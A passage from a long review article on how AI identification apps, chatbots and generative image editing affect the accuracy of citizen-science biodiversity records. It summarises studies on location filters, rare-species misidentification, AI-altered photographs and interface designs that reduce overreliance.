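| *Pueraria montana* (kudzu) | 9% | 67% | 100% |
| *Solanum elaeagnifolium* | 8% | 18% | 68% |

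The model could recognise most of these plants from the picture, but the location filter kept the right name from ranking first. For 61 plants that already grow around Ottawa, the location made no significant difference. The low failure rate that iNaturalist reported for its nearby list was an average over all kinds of observations, few of which would have been of newly arrived species.

These arrivals were simulated with photographs of plants that had grown elsewhere. Most were research-grade iNaturalist photographs, so the model may have trained on some of them, which would inflate its accuracy in the tests without a location. Charron and colleagues counted only the first suggestion, so the right name could have been further down the list. Even so, an observer who follows the first suggestion for one of these plants in Ottawa will nearly always be wrong.

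Charron and colleagues recommend getting around the filter by choosing a name before entering the location, or by tapping the option to include species not expected nearby. One of these researchers found that most of the suggestions that then appeared were accurate. But phones usually add the location automatically, and leaving it out makes suggestions less accurate for ordinary observations. It makes more sense to look at the wider list when a plant doesn't match any species on the first list, though observers will notice this only if they compare the plant closely with the suggested species.

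### Species with few photographs

iNaturalist's filter gave too much weight to geography in the Ottawa test, but general-purpose chatbots can give it too little. Sembrandopaz, a community conservation group in Colombia, used ChatGPT to sort thousands of camera-trap pictures because the group had few specialists to consult. The group told ChatGPT that one small mammal was in Colombia, but it still suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives between Mexico and Panama. An expert identified the animal as an opossum.

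This led to a larger test, which Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready*, ran on 10,000 research-grade iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates that occur in Colombia. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, had to name the family, genus and species of each animal. It named the right species in 948 cases, or 9.5%. Paez Salamanca also estimated its accuracy for poorly photographed species, which he defined by the number of research-grade photographic records that 90% of the species in each group exceed:

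| Group | Correct species, all photographs | Estimated accuracy for poorly photographed species |
|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Birds | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| Fishes | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Mammals | 17.2% | 41.0% |
| Reptiles | 18.9% | 10.8% |

The second column comes from a statistical model that gives full weight to answers GPT-5.2 marked as high confidence, half weight to medium and a quarter to low. For every group except reptiles, the model's estimate for poorly photographed species is higher than the plain accuracy for the whole group, which is odd if these species are the hardest to identify. The weighting seems unlikely to explain all of that gap, so the first column is the safer guide to how often GPT-5.2 was right.

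The overall pattern is more convincing than the individual estimates. Accuracy stayed low for species with few photographic records and rose mainly for those with hundreds or thousands. It was also generally lower for recently described species. Tests with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini showed similar patterns. These results don't prove that the number of iNaturalist pictures caused the difference, because companies don't disclose exactly what their models learned from, and rarely photographed animals may also be harder to recognise.

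The test was deliberately hard. GPT-5.2 had to guess a species even when the picture was unclear, and it couldn't give a broader answer such as "some kind of frog". Rare animals also made up a much larger share of the sample than they would of a volunteer's own pictures. The results therefore don't give the error rate for everyday use, and they don't cover iNaturalist's own model or newer chatbots. No volunteers took part, so the study shows where people would encounter wrong suggestions but not how many they would accept.

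Some of the errors would be easy to notice. When GPT-5.2 got a fish wrong, it often named an animal that wasn't a fish. A plausible mistake, such as an old name for a newly recognised species, is more dangerous. Sembrandopaz photographed a porcupine that scientists had described as *Coendou vossi* only in 2025, and the AI gave it the name used in earlier sources. A volunteer who looked up that name would find books and websites that seem to support it.

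### Why unusual records are hard to defend

The first record of an invasive plant may let an agency remove it while there are only a few, which is far cheaper than trying to control it later. A new site for a rare species can change which land a government protects. Another record of a common daisy, by comparison, adds little to what scientists know. Observers who make the unusual finds have evidence that almost nobody else has, but the software is most likely to suggest the wrong species for them.

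Sometimes a rare species never gets an accepted record. *Castilleja christii* grows at a single site in Idaho, and of 31 iNaturalist observations since 2021, only ten had reached research grade when Bürger and Chory wrote. For *C. puberula*, a plant of conservation concern in Colorado, the software often suggests one of two more common paintbrushes, and many observations remain unconfirmed. iNaturalist exports only research-grade records to GBIF, so an observer can identify such a plant correctly and the record may still be missing from the data that most scientists download.

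The observer may also defer to the AI's suggestion before anybody else sees the record. A beginner who thinks a plant looks unfamiliar will see a list of familiar local species, each with a photograph. In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, even expert birders usually abandoned a correct answer when three matching pictures supported the AI's wrong one. Nobody in the plant or vertebrate studies ran the same test on volunteers, but a list of only the expected species could well have a similar effect.

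Other identifiers have good reason to doubt an unusual claim. Under iNaturalist's blog post *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, a user reported looking at the 20 most unexpected records from Alaska. About 18 were probably errors and two were possible discoveries. Someone who rejected all 20 would be right about nine times out of ten but would discard both possible discoveries. By Bayes' rule, if a species has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the observer needs evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the identification is right as if it is wrong to reach even odds.

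A single photograph often can't provide that much. Charron and colleagues give the example of two grasses, *Echinochloa crus-galli* and *E. muricata*, that botanists separate by a line of tiny hairs inside the flower. Seeing the hairs takes a strong lens and some dissection. They also found that pictures of leaves alone produced worse suggestions than pictures of flowers. An observer who suspects something unusual should therefore photograph several parts of the plant, and keep a specimen if that is legal and safe. It also helps when people who agree with an identification explain why, and since July 2026 iNaturalist has let users of its new app add a remark when they agree.

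If the evidence isn't good enough to identify a species, a broader name may be more useful than a precise guess. Charron and colleagues describe how researchers found an invasive lizard, *Aspidoscelis sonorae*, which others had mistaken for a native species, by searching photographs identified only to genus. During iNaturalist's third accuracy test, a reviewer found what appeared to be the first Mexican record of a salamander, *Bolitoglossa dofleini*, which earlier identifiers had misidentified. The reviewer was still waiting for other specialists to confirm the record, but could make the case only because the photograph was available to re-examine.

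The Canadian study also includes a real arrival, *Echium plantagineum*, which Brian Van Hezewijk photographed in Canada and posted on iNaturalist. He probably didn't use a suggestion, since the record lacks the icon that marks one. When Charron and colleagues ran his picture through the software with the location set to Ottawa, the right species appeared only after they asked for plants not expected nearby. Van Hezewijk had also sent dried flowers to the inspection agency, which confirmed the identification. By the time its staff visited the site, it had been paved over and the plants were gone.

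## When AI edits the evidence or writes the account

When an app suggests the wrong name for something in a photograph, anyone who doubts the name can check it against the unchanged photograph. Generative AI can also alter the photograph itself or write the account of what the observer saw. Unless the observer kept the original, anyone who checks the record later may have only the AI's version.

Marie Hosch, an eBird reviewer, told 10,000 Birds about reports of rarities "confirmed by Merlin". She can usually reject these reports when the observer attaches a recording, because it still contains the real bird's song. If software had altered the song to match the suggested name, the recording would have supported the misidentification.

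### A blackbird in Brazil

In a case that came to light in 2026, an iNaturalist user posted a photograph of what looked like a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil. The species lives in North America, and nobody had recorded it in that part of Brazil. The bird was really an epaulet oriole, a common local species that is also mostly black with a patch of colour on the shoulder. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, the photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool had added parts of a red-winged blackbird. Somebody noticed, and the picture no longer appears in the database.

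Press reports often merge this record with researchers' demonstration on another photograph, but Ryan distinguishes them in *The Creatures Born From Code*. Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, published the commentary *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI* in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. In the demonstration, they gave Google's Gemini 3 a picture of an epaulet oriole from the Macaulay Library, which holds eBird's photographs and recordings, with the prompt "make this look better".

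eBird reproduces the result, which almost perfectly resembles a red-winged blackbird, a bird from a different genus. The prompt did not name a species or ask for any change to the plumage. Lees and colleagues expect that the picture would fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. One edited picture makes the Brazilian photographer's story believable, but it can't show how often such edits change the species or how many experts they would deceive.

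### How many photographs AI has altered

Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000. About 600 of those were flagged as fully generated, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. Researchers have also found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and WikiAves, a Brazilian bird site. None of these counts is an estimate of the true total, because nobody checked a random sample.

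In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user suspects that some flags are mistaken. Others think that some images that need a flag don't get one, because many people don't know the flag exists and identifiers may look twice only when a species is out of range. The Brazilian blackbird attracted attention because it was so far outside its range. If the AI tool had turned the oriole into another common Brazilian bird, the record might well have gone unquestioned.

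One of these users gave Gemini two photographs, a close-up of a moth and a slightly blurred picture of a spider, and asked for a new image based on each. Gemini copied the spider picture's blur and grain as well as its subject. Another user used to spot fakes because they looked too good to be genuine, and admitted that this no longer worked. A reverse image search, which finds copies of existing pictures, wouldn't help either, because the images were new.

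To measure the missing detection rate, the same user proposed that iNaturalist staff upload some generated observations from designated test accounts and count how many people flag. If people flagged one in ten, and the test images were typical, the 1,400 flags would imply about 14,000 altered or generated images. That would be only 0.002% of the total, while reviewers in iNaturalist's first accuracy test judged 2% of research-grade records incorrect. Ordinary misidentification is therefore probably a much larger source of error for now, although one convincing false record can matter a great deal to someone mapping a rare species.

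### Innocent edits and deliberate fakes

In *How widespread use of generative AI for images and video can affect the environment and environmental science*, Rillig (2024) expected the risks to come mostly from deception by "bad actors". Lees now thinks that people who "beautify" real photographs are probably a much more common problem than people who pass off generated ones as real. iNaturalist similarly tells its users that people almost always use editing tools in good faith.

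A well-meant edit can destroy the feature that identifies the animal. eBird shows a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow before and after AI "enhancement". The software replaced the food in the bird's bill with an invented lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but grasshopper sparrows lack. eBird warns that its curators could find such changes very hard to detect.

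Sometimes a phone alters a photo without the observer choosing to edit it. In *AI Generated or Enhanced Images as "observations"*, an iNaturalist user describes photographing something through a window at night. The screen was black, but the phone produced a detailed, painted-looking picture and did not save the dark original. The user says the picture shows what was there, which may be true, but nobody else can check. iNaturalist generally accepts automatic phone processing unless it has clearly made the picture inaccurate.

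Even a fully generated image may have an innocent explanation. A contributor to *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* says that people often post one because they couldn't photograph the organism and think they should provide a picture. But the image shows only what the observer believed. Somebody who mistakes another bird for a painted bunting and asks for a picture of one will get a convincing painted bunting. The software would produce the same picture whether the observer was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. eBird tells observers without a photograph to provide a written description or a sketch made at the time.

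Other images have no known innocent explanation. Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist, found an AI-generated image in an iNaturalist record of a dead leaf mantis, supposedly from a Malaysian forest. The animal's head, antennae and body pattern matched nothing he had seen. In November 2025 Lees recognised a fake image of a willow tit on a Scottish birding site from the bird's deformed feet and beak. Both men caught the fakes because they knew the animals' anatomy in detail, and many groups of insects have few such specialists.

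The two largest platforms agree on generated images but differ on editing:

| | eBird and the Macaulay Library | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction in photographs | Only at very low levels | Allowed |
| Cleaning up sound recordings | Light filters only, no noise reduction | Sound isolation filters allowed |
| AI upscaling (adding detail to a small picture) | Not allowed | Not allowed |
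| Real photograph with too much editing | Stays public with an "Over-edited" tag; hidden if it no longer shows the animal reliably | Users can vote that it is inaccurate, which keeps the record out of research grade |
| Fully generated image | Hidden from the public | Hidden, and the record cannot be research grade |

iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* asks users to assume that the person who posted it meant well. eBird also starts by contacting the contributor, but it treats a rare-bird record supported by a generated image as falsified. An observer who really saw the bird and wanted only to illustrate it could therefore lose a true record.

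All these rules depend on somebody noticing that AI was used. A contributor to *AI edited vs AI generated images* warns that automatic detectors are not foolproof and often go out of date quickly. Lees and colleagues want platforms to authenticate images, check their metadata (the technical information stored with a file) and teach users what AI editing can do. Education should work best on photographers who don't realise they are changing the evidence. It won't stop hoaxers, so authentication matters more in their case. However, one forum user says that iNaturalist's upload process currently removes some of the metadata that could help.

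### Where automation bias ends

The Brazilian photographer could have compared the edited picture with the original, or with a memory of the bird. Trusting the AI's version despite seeing that the shoulder has changed colour is automation bias, whereas never making the comparison is complacency. The reports don't say which happened.

An identifier who sees only the edited photograph has nothing on the screen to contradict it, and photographs usually deserve a lot of weight. An answer of "red-winged blackbird" would match the picture but misidentify the bird. The error would come from the contaminated evidence, and the identifier may have shown no bias.

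The usual protections don't work well against contamination. Ten people who identified the edited oriole independently might all call it a red-winged blackbird, because they would all have seen the same false picture, and iNaturalist's formula would give the name a perfect score. An altered photograph could also help train the next identification tool, since Merlin learns from pictures in the Macaulay Library.

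The edit doesn't change the location, which is one clue to a fake and made the Brazilian record suspicious. But real birds also turn up in unlikely places. In June 2026 birders celebrated the sighting of a western reef heron, usually found in Africa and southern Europe, in a seaside town in north Wales. If convincing fakes become common, honest observers will need more than a photograph to support a record like that.

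### When AI writes the account

A written description may be the only evidence of a bird that nobody photographed. eBird's *How to document your sightings* asks observers to describe features, ideally at least three, that set the species apart, and to explain how they ruled out similar birds. It recommends taking notes while the bird is still in view.

A chatbot could meet most of these requirements without any information about the encounter. Given only the words "glossy ibis", it could list the right field marks and explain how the bird differs from a white-faced ibis. Its account would describe the species rather than the bird the observer saw. eBird considers details such as the perch, the light and the distance less useful for identification, but a reviewer might now value them more as signs that somebody was there, although a chatbot can invent them too.

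An observer might also give a chatbot real notes and ask it only to improve the prose. If the observer wrote "streaky sparrow, pale below", the chatbot might add a throat stripe because many sparrows have one, much as the image editor did. Anyone with the original notes could find the addition, but without them the observed and invented details look alike.

Published examples of AI-written rare-bird reports are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that they are uncommon, because a good one would read like a careful birder's work. In *Stance on AI assistants to write responses to identifications?*, an iNaturalist identifier describes suspected chatbot use in a dispute over an identification. The identifier reports rejecting a species name and citing a recent scientific paper that showed why it was wrong for that location. The observer and another user replied with arguments longer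 than an essay, which mixed up experts' names and places. After the identifier called the replies AI-written and pointed out the errors, the observation disappeared.

The identifier inferred the use of AI from the writing, which doesn't prove it. But the story shows how a long, fluent argument can make a mistake harder to correct. The identifier also praises an observer who used a chatbot and recent research to find a possible name for a very rare species, then asked the identifier to check it against look-alikes. In that case, the photograph was still available to test the suggested name.

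The platforms' rules on text are much less developed than those on images. eBird's ban on AI-generated media covers photographs, video and sound, and its advice on descriptions doesn't mention AI. iNaturalist prohibits machine-generated content, but a contributor to *AI Images and how to Flag them?* explains that the rule was meant for unsupervised scripts that post faster than any person could. It is unclear whether the rule covers a user who pastes one paragraph from a chatbot. Zooniverse's rule against using tools such as ChatGPT without permission is clearer, but it applies to classification tasks rather than field notes.

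### Whether a fluent explanation persuades more than a name

A chatbot's explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing than the answer alone. This matters for identification apps too. In June 2025 iNaturalist said Google's charitable arm was giving it $1.5 million to build identification tools with generative AI. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that users reacted badly to the news.

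Most of the experimental evidence comes from outside citizen science. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested 342 students at a Chinese university on reasoning and evaluating information. The students gave a first answer and rated their confidence. One group then answered again without help, while two groups discussed each question with ChatGPT in up to three exchanges before giving a final answer.

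Students who used ChatGPT without restrictions accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations and became more confident in their answers. Those who also completed a short reflection exercise before giving their final answer accepted 39.7% and were better at judging how much they had relied on ChatGPT. An observer who has discussed a sighting with a chatbot may likewise struggle to tell afterwards which parts of the account came from memory.

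But every student who received ChatGPT's advice could also discuss it, and no group saw the recommended answer alone, so we can't tell from the 62.4% how much the explanations contributed. Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing this. Written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and confident wording in the bird study by Morrison and colleagues had no clear effect on whether people rejected wrong advice. People may well accept a coherent story more readily than a bare label, but these experiments don't establish that.

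They also differ from fieldwork in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Ren's students could reread the question, whereas a birder cannot look again at a bird that has gone. But the birder was there and may remember something that contradicts the chatbot. A direct test could show birders a ten-second film, then give some of them a wrong name and others the same wrong name with a fluent description. If the second group later reported remembering more features that were not in the film, the description would have changed their account of what they saw as well as their identification.

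### Keeping participants' own accounts first

*A New Model for Youth-Driven Community Change* (De la Vega-Taboada, 2026) describes a youth project in Cartagena, Colombia, that used AI to comment on volunteers' ideas and alter their photographs. The volunteers were 12 students, aged 14 on average, in the poor neighbourhood of El Pozón. They walked around with an app, photographed things that helped or harmed people's health, and recorded their own explanations. The researchers brought in AI only afterwards, when the group was discussing what to do, so the students' original observations remained direct evidence.

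The students also proposed solutions before they heard the AI's feedback. A researcher entered each proposal into SecureGPT, a more private version of ChatGPT, and asked for three strengths, three weaknesses and five questions. Another team member read the answer aloud, and the facilitator corrected technical errors. The students had first planned to persuade residents to manage their waste better. After hearing a question from SecureGPT about whether the area had enough waste infrastructure, they added containers to the plan. They had also wanted to fill some unfinished planters with sand or cement, because standing water in them could breed mosquitoes. After the feedback mentioned possible effects on drainage, they chose removable lids instead.

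The group then agreed on changes to its photographs, which a researcher made with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. The presentation included only AI output that the students had agreed to. The students showed the pictures to 38 decision-makers, and a police inspector later said, "We need to place those lids, those that were shown in the picture". A real version of the waste container in one picture would have been too large and heavy for the collection company to handle, so the company agreed to put two smaller containers inside the school.

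Like the Brazilian blackbird, these pictures were artificial, but they showed a possible future, and the researchers presented them as aspirations rather than technical designs. But the inspector's remark suggests how quickly people can start to treat a realistic image as the plan.

It is harder to tell whether the students' views came first. They controlled what the group presented, but they changed both proposals after the feedback. They may have recognised good advice or deferred to AI that sounded confident, and the study had no comparison group without AI. The researchers also ran the sessions they were evaluating, and the students belonged to an established ecology group that may have been unusually ready to argue. School staff later reported lasting improvements, but the researchers did not check these systematically.

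While preparing for the project, the researchers judged that SecureGPT's questions would engage students better than its direct advice. *From environmental observation to shared narratives through human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes the AIRE framework, which similarly relies on questions. The framework is meant to help communities turn their observations into shared accounts through four phases: Connect, Reflect, Create and Share. It gives AI separate, limited roles: maintaining continuity in the relationship, helping people feel safe enough to contribute, and assisting with the synthesis. Human facilitators guide the process, and the community keeps control of its data, its narratives and who gets credit.

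After a flood, for instance, an AI system used this way might ask residents what they noticed first instead of writing the story for them. But its questions can still put ideas into their accounts. "How fast was the brown water rising?" suggests that the water was brown and rising, whereas "What did you notice about the water?" leaves the answer open. In Cartagena, SecureGPT's question about infrastructure pointed the students towards containers.

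AIRE is a proposal, and researchers have yet to test its hypotheses that taking part will give people more control over their narratives, a stronger emotional connection to nature and a greater sense of belonging across generations. None of these hypotheses concerns accuracy, and a community could feel that an account was fully its own even if the AI had supplied one of the details. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to compare the finished accounts with notes that participants made before they used the AI.

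## Changing the interface: judging first, warnings, explanations and training

Notes that people make before consulting an AI can protect both identifications and written accounts from the AI's influence. An app could collect these notes just by reordering its screens. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them judge the AI, such as explanations and displays of certainty. Most experiments on these remedies used online workers or medical staff, so their results may not apply to volunteers. The bumblebee study in the next section is a closer test.

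### Judging first

Suppose a birder hears a bird singing in a garden. Before seeing the app's suggestion, the birder notes a dry trill on one pitch, about two seconds long, from high in a conifer, and enters a provisional answer, "chipping sparrow", with 60% confidence. The app then shows its own answer, "worm-eating warbler". The birder can look for the bird before keeping or changing the first answer. The app saves both answers and the notes.

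A birder who has already read the AI's suggestion of "warbler" may hear the trill as a warbler's, but the suggestion can't influence notes written before it appeared. Recording the birder's answer first also makes any disagreement with the AI obvious. The birder's confidence rating helps in deciding how to handle that disagreement, since someone who is 95% sure after a good view should need more persuading than someone who is guessing. The form should also accept "don't know", or beginners will enter guesses.

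Judging first is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding interface steps that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing its suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI.

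| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI help. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on meals where the AI was right from about 72% to 67%. People apparently became more likely to reject good advice as well as bad.

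These figures combine all three kinds of forcing, so they don't show how much judging first contributed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds. The effect of forcing was also weaker on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. On that task, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

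*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested judging first on its own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw a working AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after entering their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

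On findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The differences and the groups were small. Taken at face value, the results mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. iRecord's first suggestion is usually right for moths and usually wrong for liverworts, so judging first would make more sense for liverworts. A project might still want volunteers to judge first for moths, because the software has not influenced those first answers.

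Judging first made little difference to omission errors. The radiologists missed 17% of actual findings when they judged first and 16% when they saw the AI's answers from the start.

Judging first mattered most for findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it in 76% of their answers if they saw the flag first and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who made this comparison only after seeing the main results, suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings. If they are right, judging first could be useful for everyday bird records, where a mistake seems to matter little.

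### Clinging to a first answer, or giving it up anyway

The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. People may defend a first answer because they have put effort into it, or because they look for evidence that supports it. These radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A volunteer who enters the wrong warbler species could likewise keep that answer when the app suggests the right one.

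In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, all the birders judged first, yet even experts often gave up correct answers. Judging first also does little for beginners who can identify very few birds alone, because they have few correct answers to protect.

Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which judging first made no detectable difference and another in which it improved predictions only marginally. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

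The type of question may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out a plan. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a project shouldn't choose questions only because users like them. A bird app could ask users what assumptions lie behind its suggestion, such as that the song isn't a mockingbird's imitation.

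In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used an AI to write answers to employees' questions from a reference document. The forcing steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false statements in the AI's text. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A birder could likewise add an app's list of field marks to their own notes, even if the list contradicts them. An app can guard against this by locking the first notes and storing later additions in a separate field.

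Users may also dislike the extra work. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing designs more complex, and those who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to like and trust the system less. Radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, although they didn't take noticeably longer. Volunteers can stop using an app they find tedious. In the experiment by Pankiv and Kloetzer, more students dropped out of the group that had to identify birds themselves than out of the Merlin group.

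Forcing may suit some volunteers better than others. On the full meal task, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, but that improvement could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient. A project could therefore ask for a first answer only on difficult species, which would also save volunteers some typing.

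### Checks that come after the volunteer's answer

Software can also check an answer after the volunteer gives it, and alert the volunteer only if it finds a likely mistake. The volunteer still judges first, but has no extra step on most records.

LabelAId (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for Project Sidewalk, a community mapping project. Volunteers explore street photographs online and label things that help or hinder wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and broken pavement. Other users normally check the labels, but they may share the labelers' misunderstandings.

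LabelAId uses where and how a person placed a label to estimate whether it is wrong. A "curb ramp" far from any junction, for example, is probably a driveway, and a label is more likely to be wrong if the person didn't zoom in or add any details. The researchers turned such clues into eight rules, used them to mark about 196,000 unchecked labels as probably right or wrong, and trained a model on the results. They then refined the model with a small number of expert-checked labels.

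When the model flags a label as a possible mistake, a box prompts the person to confirm it and gives a tip, such as not to label driveways as curb ramps. The person can keep the label, remove it or look at examples of common mistakes. The software doesn't suggest a different label.

Li and colleagues tested it with 34 people who were new to Project Sidewalk. These were paid recruits, mostly young adults, rather than project volunteers. Half used the normal version and half used LabelAId on the same streets:

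| | Normal version | LabelAId |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1,347 | 1,318 |
| Wrong labels | 744 | 165 |
| Precision, all labels | 64% | 89% |
| Precision without curb-ramp labels | 78% | 86% |

The paper reports a 19.2% improvement in precision, but the difference is larger in the pooled counts. Both groups placed about the same number of correct labels, so LabelAId doesn't seem to have made people miss more. Most of the improvement came from curb ramps, which the normal group labelled wrongly 487 times and the LabelAId group 23 times. A project whose volunteers don't share a misunderstanding should expect a smaller gain.

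The software gave only 172 warnings, far too few to directly explain 579 fewer wrong labels. Li and colleagues suggest that people learned from the first few warnings. One participant had been labelling driveways until the examples showed that this was wrong. But eight of the 17 people who used LabelAId felt that an AI was observing them, which may have made them more careful. Both groups also improved by about the same amount on a quiz about the labels.

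LabelAId may have slowed people down. The group that used it took 47 minutes on average, compared with 38 minutes for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but times varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a real delay. People also disagreed about whether the warnings were distracting.

Warnings about obstacles and surface problems were unreliable, but the paper is inconsistent about how unreliable. According to its results section, only 36% of the obstacle warnings and 38% of the surface warnings were right, but in its discussion section nearly the same figures are given as the share that were wrong. People rejected 83% of the obstacle warnings and 73% of the surface warnings. That was mostly good judgement if most of the warnings were wrong, but otherwise people were ignoring good advice.

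eBird's photo check also comes after the observer has entered a species, and it speaks up only when the model confidently disagrees. Because it rarely interrupts, birders may take its warnings more seriously, but it also lets many mistakes through. eBird lists several situations in which it gives no message: the model found no bird, found too many, couldn't identify any of them confidently, or identified only a species that would be unusual there. An observer who takes silence as approval could therefore be wrong.

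The check is also not fully independent of the Merlin app, because both use the same underlying technology. If Merlin misidentifies a photograph and the observer enters that name, the check may well make the same mistake. The check can also pick out the wrong bird, such as a more visible one beside a snipe hidden in grass. eBird gives no figures on how many records the check corrects or how often birders accept a wrong correction.

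### When explanations help

An explanation is useful if it makes the suggestion easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the explanation is that a bird has two white wing bars, the observer can look for them in seconds. But if it is the line of tiny hairs that distinguishes the two *Echinochloa* grasses, most people will probably accept the name without checking.

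Easy checking may be one reason similar photographs helped most in the mushroom experiments. The app also showed heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, most of the festival visitors who saw explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar photographs, and the researchers got the impression that people found the heat maps hard to understand.

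Explanations can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested four kinds of visual explanation for bird identifications, people judged 54% to 67% of the wrong identifications to be correct. These figures don't show how many they would have accepted without an explanation. But in the meal experiment, people picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong and its explanation appeared immediately, so the explanations didn't protect them from its errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) warns that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without checking whether they are accurate or make sense.

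An app's explanation of its suggestion should direct people to features that experts use. In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their own photograph to ones that only listed the parts. But some boxes marked parts that weren't useful for identification. As one participant said, "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." Participants suggested that experts and users should help choose the features. An app could also name a feature that would rule out its suggestion, which would give people a reason to doubt a wrong answer.

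### Confidence, alternatives and broader answers

Displaying the AI's confidence doesn't always help people judge when to check more carefully. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure did not do detectably better than people who saw only the explanation. One person in the interviews about bird identification said, "I sort of tune out with numbers after a while." Cautious wording also made no difference in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues.

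When the software is very unsure, it may be better to hide its guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using camera-trap photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, whose volunteers label pictures of African wildlife. Participants decided whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs that the AI would have deferred to a person. They were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess.

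The researchers chose pictures for which the AI's guesses were right and wrong equally often, so hiding the guesses deprived participants of nothing useful. Hiding a more accurate AI's guesses could do harm. A bird app could similarly display "unidentified bird" instead of a doubtful name, which would encourage the birder to look without suggesting what to expect.

Showing several possible species also makes people less committed to the first name. In *PCNN* (2023), people decided whether an AI had named a bird correctly. When they saw example photographs of only the suggested species, they accepted about 85% of the names, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. When they saw examples of several likely species, they accepted 65% and were correct 65% of the time. If half of the names were right, people would have accepted 50% of the wrong names instead of 81%, and 79% of the right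 names instead of 90%. Showing several species would therefore improve accuracy with an AI that is wrong half the time, but reduce it with one that is nearly always right.

A list also has to include the right species, and iNaturalist's list may leave out a species that is new to the area. A "none of these" button would at least give the observer an easy way to reject the whole list.

When the evidence isn't enough to tell similar species apart, the app or the observer can give a broader answer. Most of the look-alikes that people failed to reject in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* belong to the same genus. For example, ten people accepted "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike, when "shrike" would have been right. Most of the mistakes in the Western Australian plant records were also in the right genus. Genus-level answers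 would have avoided those mistakes but made many correct records less precise.

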